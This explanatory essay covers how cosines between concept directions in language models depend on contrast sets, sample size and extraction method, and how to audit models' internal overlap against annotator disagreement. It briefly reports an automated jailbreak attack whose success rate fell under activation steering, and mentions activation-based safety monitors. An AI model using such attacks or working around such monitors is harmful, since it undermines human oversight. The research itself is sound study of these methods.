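With neutral text as the contrast set, the hateful direction is (4, 3) and the offensive direction is (5, 0). Both have length 5, so their cosine is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.8. In the same model, using each category as the contrast set for the other gives the directions (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine is −1. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model hardly distinguishes the two categories.

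### How the contrast set changes the cosine

With two categories, contrasting each with the other always gives −1. To see what happens with more, suppose a model has n harmful categories, and the average activation for category i is

neutral average + h + dᵢ

The part h is common to all the categories and might reflect alarming vocabulary or a request for something forbidden. The part dᵢ is unique to category i. Suppose also that the parts dᵢ all have the same length, |d|, and are at right angles to h and to one another.

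With neutral text as the contrast set, the direction for category i is h + dᵢ. When we multiply two such directions, every product except h·h is zero, so

cosine = |h|² / (|h|² + |d|²)

If h has length 3 and each own part has length 1, the cosine is 9/10, or 0.9.

Now contrast each category with the average of the others. The neutral average and h appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is dᵢ minus the average of the other own parts, so each own part has weight 1 in its own category's direction and −1/(n − 1) in every other. Multiplying two of these directions gives −n/(n − 1)² times |d|², and the squared length of each is n/(n − 1) times |d|². Dividing one by the other gives

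cosine = −1 / (n − 1)

which is −0.2 for six categories. Neither h nor |d| appears in this formula. The cosine would still be −0.2 if the shared part were 300 times as long as the own parts, so it contains no information about how much the categories have in common.

Researchers use several kinds of contrast set. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a toolkit for changing models' behaviour by adding directions to their activations, allows contrast examples that are either the opposite of the concept or unrelated to it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the average of the whole dataset, a common shortcut when no matched examples exist. If half of that dataset were neutral text and the six categories made up the rest in equal shares, the subtraction would leave some of h in place, and measuring the same model would give a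 third result.

| Contrast set | Cosine between any two of the six categories |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.9 |
| Whole dataset, half of it neutral | 0.68 |
| The other five categories | −0.2 |

The effect also appears in a real model. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic. When every example had its own neutral counterpart of similar length, structure and topic, the average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.013. When six non-moral concepts instead shared one set of 40 neutral statements, it was 0.53. The probes reached perfect accuracy at their best layer in both cases. Matching the neutral sentences removed the general differences between the concepts' examples and plain statements.

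A shared contrast set can also create overlap from noise alone. Suppose each category has ten prompts, all categories are contrasted with the same ten harmless prompts, and the activations are pure noise. Each direction is then the category's average minus the same harmless average. That shared average contributes about half of every direction's squared length, so any two directions have a cosine of about 0.5 even though the activations contain no information about the categories.

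In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts, pairing each with a named opposite, such as care with harm. An earlier project by Sofroniew and colleagues had measured each emotion against the average of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues didn't use that method because, they argue, most of the other emotions are unpleasant, so the direction for "calm" would mainly separate pleasant from unpleasant feelings rather than calm from anxiety. The direction would also shift whenever somebody added an emotion to the list.

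Researchers can also remove overlap after they have found the directions. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) subtracted from each direction the parts it shared with the ones before it. In the two-dimensional example, this would turn the offensive direction from (5, 0) into (1.8, −2.4), which is exactly at right angles to the hateful direction. They report that the resulting directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness were almost at right angles, with no cosine above 0.069, and they interpret this as a property of the model. But the subtraction would have produced these angles even if toxicity and sentiment had originally overlapped heavily.

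### What one shared direction for harm means

The finding by Shah and colleagues that 55 kinds of harm lie almost along one line fits this pattern, because all their probes used neutral text as the contrast set, which preserves h. If k directions have equal length and every pair has the same cosine c, the share of their variation that lies along a single line is

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

Reblitz-Richardson confirmed that this formula fits real probe directions closely. With 55 directions, a share of 95 per cent requires a cosine of about 0.95. In the simplified model, the shared part would then be a little over four times as long as each category's own part. Because the own parts would still be there, an AI model could produce this result and still separate racial hatred from job fraud perfectly.

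The shared direction was related to harm in at least one model. When the researchers pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B away from it, the success rate of an automated attack that tricks models into answering harmful requests fell from 94 to 50 per cent. The same change had no effect on Qwen2 7B, where the attack always succeeded.

There is little sign that the probes captured what was distinctive about each kind of harm. Shah and colleagues grouped the 55 directions by similarity and compared these groups with the broader categories in their dataset. The match was close to zero, the level expected by chance, and never exceeded 0.072 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For several probes, they also listed the ten highest-scoring words in a collection of web text. The lists for weapons and data theft, which came from different layers, shared nine of their ten words, including "the", "spokesman"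 and "Halifax".

The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same category. For a direction w, the formula is

new activations = x − (x·w / w·w) w

which leaves nothing along w for the new probe to use. Average accuracy fell only from about 90 to 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that each kind of harm involves more than a single direction. But the new probes also had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the result shows that the model carries several signs of that difference. It doesn't show that the model can tell one kind of harm from another. The new directions also lay mostly along one line, which accounted for at least 84 per cent of their variation in every layer. A better test would be to train probes on pairs of harmful categories, such as racial hatred against job fraud.

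How well such a probe could do depends on how widely individual texts scatter around their category's average, which the cosine doesn't measure. With own parts of length 1, the averages for any two categories are about 1.4 apart, however long h is. Suppose the scatter follows a bell curve. In a model where the standard deviation along the line between the two averages is 0.3, a cut-off halfway between them sorts 99 per cent of texts correctly. In a model where it is 3, the same cut-off sorts only 59 per cent correctly, which is little better than guessing. The cosine between the categories' directions is 0.9 in both models, although only the second confuses the categories.

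### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment paired each moral sentence with a matched neutral version instead of using the shared contrast set. It covered care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which is a psychological account of what people base moral judgments on. A language model wrote 40 pairs for each category, and probes trained on 32 of them provided a direction for that category.

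The average cosine between the six moral categories was 0.26, about twenty times the 0.013 for non-moral concepts matched in the same way. Cosines for individual pairs ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Fairness, probably the most disputed of the six, had cosines between 0.20 and 0.29 with the others. By the formula for neutral contrast sets, an average of 0.26 corresponds to a shared part about 0.6 times as long as the part specific to each category. By this measure, the model represents the categories as related but mostly distinct.

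The shared part may not be specifically moral, because moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having compared moral sentences with emotional ones that have no moral content. Any neutral sentences that have even slight moral content also raise the cosine.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, will form another. The directions showed no such grouping. This is weak evidence against the theory, because six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

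A probe can find a distinction that accounts for little of the variation in a model's activations. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, a clustering algorithm grouped the moral sentences by their activations without seeing the categories, and its groups hardly matched those categories. Agreement peaked at 0.032, where 1 would be a perfect match. The activations contained the information needed to separate the categories, but other differences between the sentences affected the activations more.

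### Close directions that are still different

Scherbakov and colleagues built their directions from far more text. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each concept and 1,000 for its opposite, in five languages and ten genres. The stories came in pairs with the same characters and starting situation. For example, one story might show somebody caring for a neighbour and the other might show the same person doing harm. The direction for each concept was the difference between the average for its stories and the average for its opposite's.

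In Qwen3-8B, the directions for care/harm and warmth/coldness had a cosine of 0.85, while the median cosine between warmth/coldness and the other concepts was only 0.163. Two directions that close could be noisy estimates of the same direction, so the researchers split each concept's stories into halves and calculated a direction from each half. The cosine between those two directions was typically 0.994 to 0.995.

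The researchers compared these figures as sine distances, √(1 − cosine²), which are 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. The distance between care/harm and warmth/coldness is 0.53, while the directions computed from two halves of one concept's stories are typically about 0.1 apart. After the researchers corrected for the noise that remained when they used all the stories, every concept was more than 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as its own noise could explain. Care/harm and warmth/coldness are therefore close but different directions in the model.

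It is harder to say why they are close. Both run from something good to something bad, so they may share a general good-to-bad part. In all three families of models that the researchers studied, the leading common direction among the 1,036 concepts ran from good to bad and accounted for 23 to 25 per cent of their variation. This shared part is another instance of h, and it remains because of the opposites the researchers chose. If they had contrasted warmth with gushing sentimentality instead of coldness, less of it would probably have remained.

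The stories may also overlap. People who care for others are usually warm towards them, so a story written to illustrate care will often illustrate warmth too. The two directions would then be close because the concepts occur together in the examples, just as most hateful comments are also offensive. Stories that show one without the other, such as a brusque surgeon who saves a patient or a charming swindler who ruins a client, would help to test this explanation. If the directions stayed close with these stories, that would be better evidence that the model blurs the two concepts, though we would still need to know how much people blur them.

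The overlap matters in practice, whatever its cause. A text that shifts the activations purely along the warmth direction will score 85 per cent as high on care as a text that shifts them equally far along the care direction. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore warn that a high score for one concept may come from a neighbouring one. For the same reason, a monitor for hateful comments could react to comments that are merely offensive.

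### How far a direction depends on its examples

Few studies have thousands of stories per concept. Scherbakov and colleagues tested smaller numbers by calculating directions from two separate samples and comparing them. With eight stories for a concept and eight for its opposite, the directions agreed at only 0.39 to 0.47, though each sorted new stories well, scoring 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With 128 stories on each side, agreement rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives similar figures for several kinds of behaviour. In most datasets, a direction calculated from about 100 pairs of examples had a cosine of 0.9 with one calculated from 500 pairs, and using about 150 pairs raised this to 0.95.

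High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate angle. A developer who only wants to flag hateful comments may need just a rough direction, because many directions will separate them from neutral text, but a researcher who claims that "hateful" and "offensive" overlap needs the angle itself. Random errors that are independent in the two directions usually make concepts look further apart than they are, so such errors can't explain why Shah and colleagues' directions agreed almost perfectly.

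Reblitz-Richardson had 32 pairs per moral foundation and used resampling to test whether the probe directions were stable. Each of 200 repetitions drew 32 pairs at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and trained a new probe on them. A direction counted as stable if the new directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. The later layers generally met this threshold, while the average in the first six layers was between 0.74 and 0.80.

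Resampling and split halves measure only the sampling variation within one collection of texts, not how much a direction would change if someone else had written them. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from their two story-writing models, the median cosine for the same concept was about 0.87. Changing the writer therefore moved a typical direction almost as far as changing the concept from care/harm to warmth/coldness. Directions from one writer's stories still sorted the other's stories almost perfectly.

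Reblitz-Richardson found an even larger difference between collections. The researcher used difference of means on OLMo-2 7B to calculate directions for the six moral foundations from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. These directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions for the same foundations from the original sentences. By the same method, different foundations within the original collection had an average cosine of 0.41, so they were typically more alike than the same foundation was across the two collections. Reblitz-Richardson points out that all six cosines between collections were positive, which suggests that the two collections captured something in common. With only five scenarios per foundation, much of the mismatch could be noise.

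Two sets of examples with the same labels can give opposite results. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares two directions that run from wrong answers to correct ones, each calculated from 80 pairs. One set of pairs came from questions on which the model's probabilities favoured the correct answers, and the other from questions on which they favoured the wrong answers. When projected, the two directions pointed opposite ways.

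For a contested category, the choice of examples depends on whose labels the researchers use. Hateful examples chosen by Ana's labels would include the polite proposal to remove the immigrant families, so the direction would tend to capture attacks on a community. With Carla's labels, the examples would include the swearing about drums at two in the morning, and the direction would tend to capture abusive wording. Its cosine with an "offensive" direction would probably be higher than that of Ana's direction, even though the model was the same. Majority labels would mix the two senses, and the resulting direction could fall between the other two.

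The measured overlap also depends on the extraction method. In the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between moral foundations was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with difference of means. According to Reblitz-Richardson, the gap arises because probes mainly capture what distinguishes each foundation, while a difference of means retains more of what the foundations share. Readers therefore can't directly compare cosines from studies that use different extraction methods or contrast sets.

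### Features that share a name

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a contrast set or specifying concepts in advance. It is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few of them for any one text. People or language models then name the features based on the texts that activate them.

A feature's description often doesn't distinguish it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed the descriptions that experts had written for 722 features of two small language models. There were 235 different descriptions, and 82 per cent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

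Some of this repetition is expected, because those 101 features came from 18 places in the two models, and each place may need its own plural-noun feature. But the experts' notes record differences that the short names leave out. For example, some "plural nouns" features responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and another responded in several languages.

In the standard check, a language model uses a feature's description to predict which texts will activate the feature, and the description scores well if the predictions are right. "Plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features, so this check doesn't show whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. McCann proposes a harder test using pairs of texts, where one activates the feature and the other activates only a similar feature. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5,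 the same as guessing.

The most common descriptions mostly concern grammar, so these figures don't show how often features for contested categories share a name. But those features could easily share names too. Of two features called "offensive language", one might respond to slurs and the other to personal insults. And a researcher who found no feature called "hate speech" could not conclude that the model lacked the distinction, because a feature with a vaguer name might capture it.

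### What reading activations can't yet settle

Even an accurate direction may have little effect on what the model writes. Palit and colleagues traced which internal features of Gemma 2 2B fed into a toxicity probe and which determined the model's next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the next word changed that word every time and hardly moved the toxicity score.

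Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then begins a sentence about what the platform did. A model can recognise the message as toxic and still continue with a neutral word such as "removed". The experiment covered only the next word, so toxicity might still influence a longer answer. A model's answers may keep two categories distinct even when their directions overlap inside the model, or confuse them even when the model represents them separately.

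Developers have good reasons to improve these methods anyway. Writing about Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey explains that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards research that can help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

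## Comparing the model's overlap with the human overlap

A cosine between two directions in a model and a split vote among annotators are in different units, so we can't say whether a cosine of 0.8 between "hateful" and "offensive" is more or less overlap than a five-to-four vote. A representation audit checks whether a model's internal concepts are the ones its makers or users want, so it needs a measure that applies to both people and models. One such measure is how often two labels for the same text differ, using labels from two randomly chosen annotators for people and two random draws from the model's probabilities for the model.

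### Measuring both overlaps in the same unit

The auditors first choose a reference standard. The procedure below uses the label distribution of a particular population, such as American adults. If the standard is a written policy, there is no disagreement for the model to copy, and the auditors can instead count how often the model departs from the policy.

Next they measure the human overlap. The ten annotators of the festival comment form 45 pairs. In 20 of those pairs, one person chose hate speech and the other chose offensive, so the overlap between the two categories is 20/45, or 44 per cent. If n people label a text, nᵢ of them choose category i and nⱼ choose category j, then

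human overlap = 2nᵢnⱼ / (n(n − 1))

The auditors average this over all the texts, and three labels per text are enough to do so. In the test portion of HateXplain, 405 of about 1,900 posts had a two-to-one vote between hate speech and offensive. On each of those posts, two of the three possible pairs of annotators disagreed, so the overlap between the two categories is about 14 per cent.

To measure the model's overlap, the auditors train a linear probe on the model's activations for a separate set of texts. Each annotator's vote counts as one training example, and the probe learns to give every category a probability. (Majority labels would hide some of the overlap.) If the probe gives categories i and j the probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, two labels drawn at random will split between them with probability

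model overlap = 2pᵢpⱼ

For probe probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the overlap between hate speech and offensive is 40 per cent. The figure is slightly below the annotators' 44 per cent because the human formula never pairs an annotator with themselves. Over many texts, the two formulas give the same average if the probe's probabilities match the population's opinions.

With only two categories, the gap between the overlaps has a simple meaning. If the probe is well calibrated against the votes,

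model overlap − human overlap = 2 × the probe's average squared error

where the error is the difference between the probe's probability and the true share of people. Take the uninformed model, which gives 50 per cent to texts that everyone or nobody finds toxic. People never disagree, the model's overlap is 50 per cent, and the squared error is 0.25.

The auditors then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates by resampling the texts. If the same few annotators labelled every text, the auditors should resample the annotators too.

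Finally, they correlate the model's overlap with the human overlap across texts to check whether both are high on the same texts. They compare this correlation with the noise ceiling, which they can estimate by randomly splitting each text's annotators into two halves and correlating the halves' overlaps across texts.

### An invented audit

Suppose auditors have 300 texts with ten labels each and get the results below. All the numbers are invented.

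| | Hate speech / offensive | Hate speech / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Human overlap | 20% | 5% |
| Model overlap | 22% | 15% |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 2 points (−0.3 to 4.3) | 10 points (7.7 to 12.3) |
| Correlation across texts | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If the difference between the model's overlap and people's has a standard deviation of 20 points across texts, as assumed here, the standard error is 20/√300, or about 1.2 points. Each interval extends about two standard errors either way.

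The model blurs hate speech and offensive language more than any other pair of categories, but people blur them almost as much, and mostly on the same texts. The more serious problem is between hate speech and "neither", where the model's overlap is three times the human figure and has little to do with which texts divide people. Retraining could reduce that overlap, if the probe isn't causing it. A developer who looked only at the model might try to fix the overlap between hate speech and offensive language first.

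The small difference for hate speech and offensive language doesn't prove that the model's overlap equals the human overlap. The interval includes an excess of up to 4.3 points, and the auditors would need more texts to rule that out.

### What the possible results mean

When a model's overlap matches people's on the same texts, the model may have copied their disagreement, or ambiguous wording may have affected both. Text length could also contribute. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features of political texts, and only length had a statistically significant association with disagreement between people. If activations reflect length, a probe could partly predict which texts divide people without detecting anything about the dispute. The auditors can check this by comparing texts of similar length, or by training the same kind of probe on simple word counts. If word counts predict the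 disputed texts equally well, the auditors can learn little about the model from the match.

People and a model can also have the same average overlap when they are split on entirely different texts. Suppose people split evenly on 40 per cent of the texts and agree on the rest, which gives an overlap of 20 per cent. A model that is evenly split on a different 40 per cent of the texts also has an overlap of 20 per cent, but the correlation between the two across texts would be −0.67. This model is confused, which can be seen only by comparing the overlaps item by item.

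If the model's overlap is clearly higher than people's, either the model is confused or the tool created the overlap. The auditors can check the tool by trying other layers and a probe trained only on the two categories.

Without a measure of human overlap, developers can't tell whether a model's overlap needs fixing. *DAPI* (2025) describes probes for several kinds of toxicity. The probes' directions had an average similarity of about 36 per cent, but the similarity between insults and obscenity was close to 76 per cent. The researchers concluded that the directions didn't distinguish the categories well enough and added a training penalty that pushes the directions apart. But many insults are obscene, and people may often disagree about which label fits best, so the penalty could have removed a real overlap along with any confusion.

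The model's overlap can also be lower than people's, which may mean that the model represents the category as one side of a dispute sees it. Suppose its activations place all the disputed comments firmly among the clear cases of hate speech. A probe trained on the votes wouldn't reveal this, because it learns to give disputed comments intermediate probabilities as long as the activations distinguish them from the clear cases. The auditors therefore need a second probe, trained only on texts everyone agrees on. Its probabilities will tend to be too extreme, so they should check where the disputed texts fall along its direction. If nearly all of them fall among the clear cases of hate speech, the model probably represents hate speech as the stricter side sees it.

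Models' answers sometimes lean this way. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, as in a scenario where an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value.

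Kirgis compared average ratings, which can't show whether a model's answers cover the range of human opinion. A model whose answers varied as much as people's could still be slightly more lenient on average. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Fitting a direction to each group of annotators

Matching overlaps don't show whether the people who disagree have different thresholds or mean different things. To find out, auditors can train a separate probe on each group's labels, then compare the direction (w) and cut-off (b) in the probes' formulas. Parallel directions with different cut-offs indicate a threshold difference, while diverging directions indicate a sense difference.

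Suppose a model had one activation for how badly a comment attacks a community and another for how abusive its wording is. Ana's labels would give the direction (1, 0). Ben's would give the same direction with a higher cut-off, and Carla's would give (0, 1). The cosine between Ana's and Ben's directions would be 1, and the cosine between Ana's and Carla's would be 0.

Real directions are much noisier. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of only 0.25 between ten toxicity probes, even though their training examples were all samples of the same data. Two groups with identical views could produce directions just as far apart. The auditors therefore need to know how well each group's direction agrees with itself. They can fit directions to separate halves of a group's labels and use the resulting cosine as a baseline. If the noise in the directions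 is independent, and every direction comes from the same number of labels,

corrected cosine = cosine between groups / √(cosine within group A × cosine within group B)

If the cosine between two groups is 0.20 and the cosine within each group is 0.25, the corrected figure is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, so the groups are judging much the same thing. Without the correction, 0.20 would look like a sharp difference in meaning.

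A more practical check, which doesn't require measuring an angle, is to exchange directions. The auditors score new comments along Ana's direction and choose the threshold that best fits Ben's labels. If this predicts Ben's labels as well as his own direction does, the only difference the probe detects between him and Ana is in their thresholds.

Both groups should label the same texts, or the directions may differ because the texts do. Missing labels can also distort the comparison. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a dataset in which one annotator gave a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of that person's apparent disagreement with the others came from the gaps. A probe trained with every gap counted as a "no" would learn a direction that reflects which items the annotator skipped.

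Choosing the groups is also difficult. Xu and Jurgens list a toxicity dataset that would suit this test, by Goyal and colleagues (2022), with separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* reports that toxicity labels tend to differ more the further apart annotators are in religiousness or in their views on the harm of toxicity, so comparing the extremes may be more informative than comparing neighbouring groups. But because background explains so little about individual labels, people within a demographic group may use "toxic" in several senses.

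Grouping people by how they label avoids that problem. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that learns a vector for each annotator. Training moves the vectors of people who regularly disagree further apart. On hate speech, the vectors for White and non-White annotators formed noticeably separate regions. But Ana's and Ben's vectors could also end up far apart if their thresholds led them to disagree often enough, so distance alone doesn't show that two people use a word in different senses.

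*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) comes closer to separating the two, although it examines words instead of activations. It estimates how strongly each of 200 words counts towards toxicity for each demographic group, then correlates the groups' rankings of the words. Two groups that rank the words alike but label different numbers of comments toxic probably differ in threshold.

The distinction affects how developers can personalise a model. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compares ways to adjust a language model's sensitivity to toxicity for each user without retraining it. A sensitivity setting would work for Ana and Ben but not for Carla. A setting that followed Ana's scale would still show Carla abusive wording that she finds hateful, and would remove polite political arguments that she accepts.

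### How people use film tags

The most complete method for separating thresholds from senses comes from research on film recommendations. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) studied tags such as "funny" and "violent" that users attach to films. They call differences in threshold "subjectivity of degree" and differences in sense "subjectivity of sense".

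They began with a recommender model that had learned only from users' star ratings. The model represents each film as a list of numbers, much as a language model represents a text. To find a direction for "violent", the researchers took pairs of films that the same user had tagged, where the user had called one film violent and given the other only different tags. They then looked for the direction w that minimised the sum, over all pairs, of

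log(1 + e^−(w·x₁ − w·x₂))

where x₁ represents the film tagged "violent" and x₂ the other film. Each term is small when the violent film scores much higher. Comparing films within each user's own tags largely removes differences in threshold. Afterwards, the researchers can give each user a personal cut-off along the shared direction, at the point that fits the user's tags best.

To find different senses, they divided the users into clusters and fitted a direction to each. They then moved every user to the cluster whose direction best ordered that user's films, fitted the directions again, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. An auditor can start with one cluster and add more until the improvement is negligible.

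The table shows how often the method put pairs of films in the right order.

| Tag | One direction for everyone | One direction per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tag with three senses | 61.5% | 92.2% |
| "Monsters" (zombies, ghosts or vampires) | 71.8% | 89.2% |
| "Relationship" (family, friendship or love story) | 63.4% | 84.0% |
| Romance | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Comedy | 62.0% | 67.6% |
| Released in an odd-numbered year | 50.5% | 59.3% |

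Göpfert and colleagues made the "monsters" and "relationship" tags by merging real ones. For each user they kept only one of the original meanings, so one user's "monsters" were always zombies and another's were always vampires. The clusters recovered much of this hidden difference. The researchers had no data on whether users mean different things by a natural tag such as "funny", so the experiment shows that the method can find different senses of a tag, but not how common they are.

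In the last row, clustering raised accuracy by almost nine points for "odd-numbered year", a tag that means the same thing to everyone. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can overfit and improve accuracy even where there are no separate senses. Comedy gained less than this meaningless tag, so its gain is no evidence of different senses. The merged tags gained more, between 17 and 21 points. An audit of "hateful" should also include a meaningless label, to show how much clustering improves accuracy when there are no separate senses.

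The evidence that the method handles thresholds better is weaker. In the simplest simulation, where users had different thresholds, the scores from within-user comparisons had a correlation of 0.671 with the films' true values, compared with 0.566 for an ordinary probe that ignored thresholds. But the correlations were almost the same when all users had the same threshold, at 0.674 and 0.569. Most of the advantage of the within-user comparisons must therefore have come from something other than handling different thresholds.

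Adapting the method to hate speech would be fairly simple. Comments would replace films, a language model's activations would replace the recommender's numbers, and annotators' labels would replace tags. HateXplain, with about 240 posts per annotator, might have enough labels per person. Eight searches of the preprint literature found no study that had adapted the method this way. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It uses the same learned criteria for everyone but weights them differently for each person.

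### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' internal directions with human labels on a larger scale. It covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions.

The researchers used AI to expand a set of psychologists' scenarios to about 200 for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. Another 200 or so scenarios described people breaking social conventions. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activations for the social-convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then scored Reddit posts along the resulting directions and checked whether posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher than non-moral posts.

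Posts about every moral foundation scored higher on average than non-moral posts in all seven models without instruction training, but the separation was modest. The average distance between the two groups of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the spread within a group. In the typical model, a random post about authority outscored a random non-moral post 61 per cent of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56 per cent of the time. Chance would be 50 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues reported results from the layer that separated the posts best. In Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training, the order was reversed in a third of the layers.

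The causal evidence is stronger. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the models' activations in varying amounts and gave the models a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the relevant score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. These changes lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked. The directions therefore influence what models answer, unlike the toxicity features that Palit and colleagues removed without changing the model's next word.

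Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral geometry as aligned with human judgments, but their experiment uses human labels only to sort posts into groups. They kept only posts with a single label and high confidence, which excludes many of the posts an audit of disagreement would need. Their results show that clear examples of a foundation tend to score higher on its direction, but not whether models are unsure about the same posts as people.

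The comparison matters most for loyalty and authority. When the researchers calculated directions from one foundation to another, the posts about these two were only 0.06 to 0.27 spreads apart, and they conclude that none of the 14 models separates the two well. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance. But people may also find loyalty and authority hard to tell apart, since a soldier who disobeys an order can be both disloyal and insubordinate. To decide whether the models are confused, researchers would need to know how often one annotator labels a post as loyalty and another labels it as authority.

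Reblitz-Richardson also found loyalty and authority to be the closest pair, though still clearly distinct. That study compared the angles between directions, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how well a direction from short scenarios separates real Reddit posts. If that direction transfers badly to posts, the distance on Reddit could be small even when the model represents the two foundations quite differently. This is plausible because Reblitz-Richardson's directions for the same foundation matched poorly across two collections of text.

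The studies' findings on sanctity also differ. In 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, sanctity was separate from the other foundations, while Reblitz-Richardson found that it was most consistently paired with care. The studies used different measures. Reblitz-Richardson also used smaller models without instruction training, included liberty as a sixth foundation and averaged activations over each sentence, while Yu and colleagues used only the last token. These differences mean that neither result can count as a failed replication of the other. Neither study found the theory's two groups of foundations, and Yu and colleagues point out that this division isn't stable across human cultures either.

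### Tests against annotators' votes

The same eight searches found no published study that tests whether a model's activations track annotators' disagreement about individual toxic or hateful texts. One may exist outside the preprint literature, but the central comparison in this kind of audit appears largely untried.

The closest test is in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which uses probes to predict how members of a demographic group divided their answers to an opinion survey question. The probes read a model's activations just before it answers the question on the group's behalf. The researchers test each probe on a group left out of its training, and compare its predictions with the model's own answers and with the average distribution for other groups. The second comparison matters because groups often answer alike, so a probe could look accurate without picking up anything specific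 to the group. In an earlier pilot, a plain probe did worse than a simple statistical method that pulls uncertain estimates towards an average.

This design uses real distributions of human answers, as an audit should, but it tests whether a model represents what a named group thinks. A model could do that well and still have a confused concept of "hateful" when nobody mentions a group.

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a probe for duty-based ethics with one for utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their consequences. Mistral 7B's choices varied more on scenarios where the two probes conflicted more, with a correlation of 0.362. Other models showed a similar relationship. The researchers caution that hard scenarios might increase both the conflict and the variation. They compared the probes with the models' choices, not people's,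 so the result doesn't show that the conflict matches a human dispute.

Researchers could run a direct test with existing data. They could train a probe on the votes for the 990 conversations in DICES and audit it on the separate set of 350, which has over 100 usable ratings per conversation. They would have to train the probe only on the American ratings, since the set of 350 has no others. If the differences varied as much as in the invented audit, 350 conversations would be enough to estimate the gap between the model's overlap and people's to within about two percentage points. With so many ratings per conversation, the noise ceiling would also be high enough to compare individual conversations meaningfully.

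## What reward models do with disagreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from annotators' choices between two responses to the same prompt, and a chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Annotators' disagreement about whether a response is harmful can affect the chatbot only through those scores.

### What the gap between two scores leaves out

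Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If a share p of people prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

For 60 per cent, this is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Two different populations can produce that gap. In one, everybody leans slightly towards A and would pick it six times out of ten. In the other, 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B. People in the first population would hardly mind which response the chatbot gave, while in the second either response would displease a large group.

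Researchers can't tell these populations apart by asking each person once. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions. If people made the same choice again without remembering their first answer, everyone with a firm preference would repeat it, but only 52 per cent of the leaners (0.6² + 0.4²) would.

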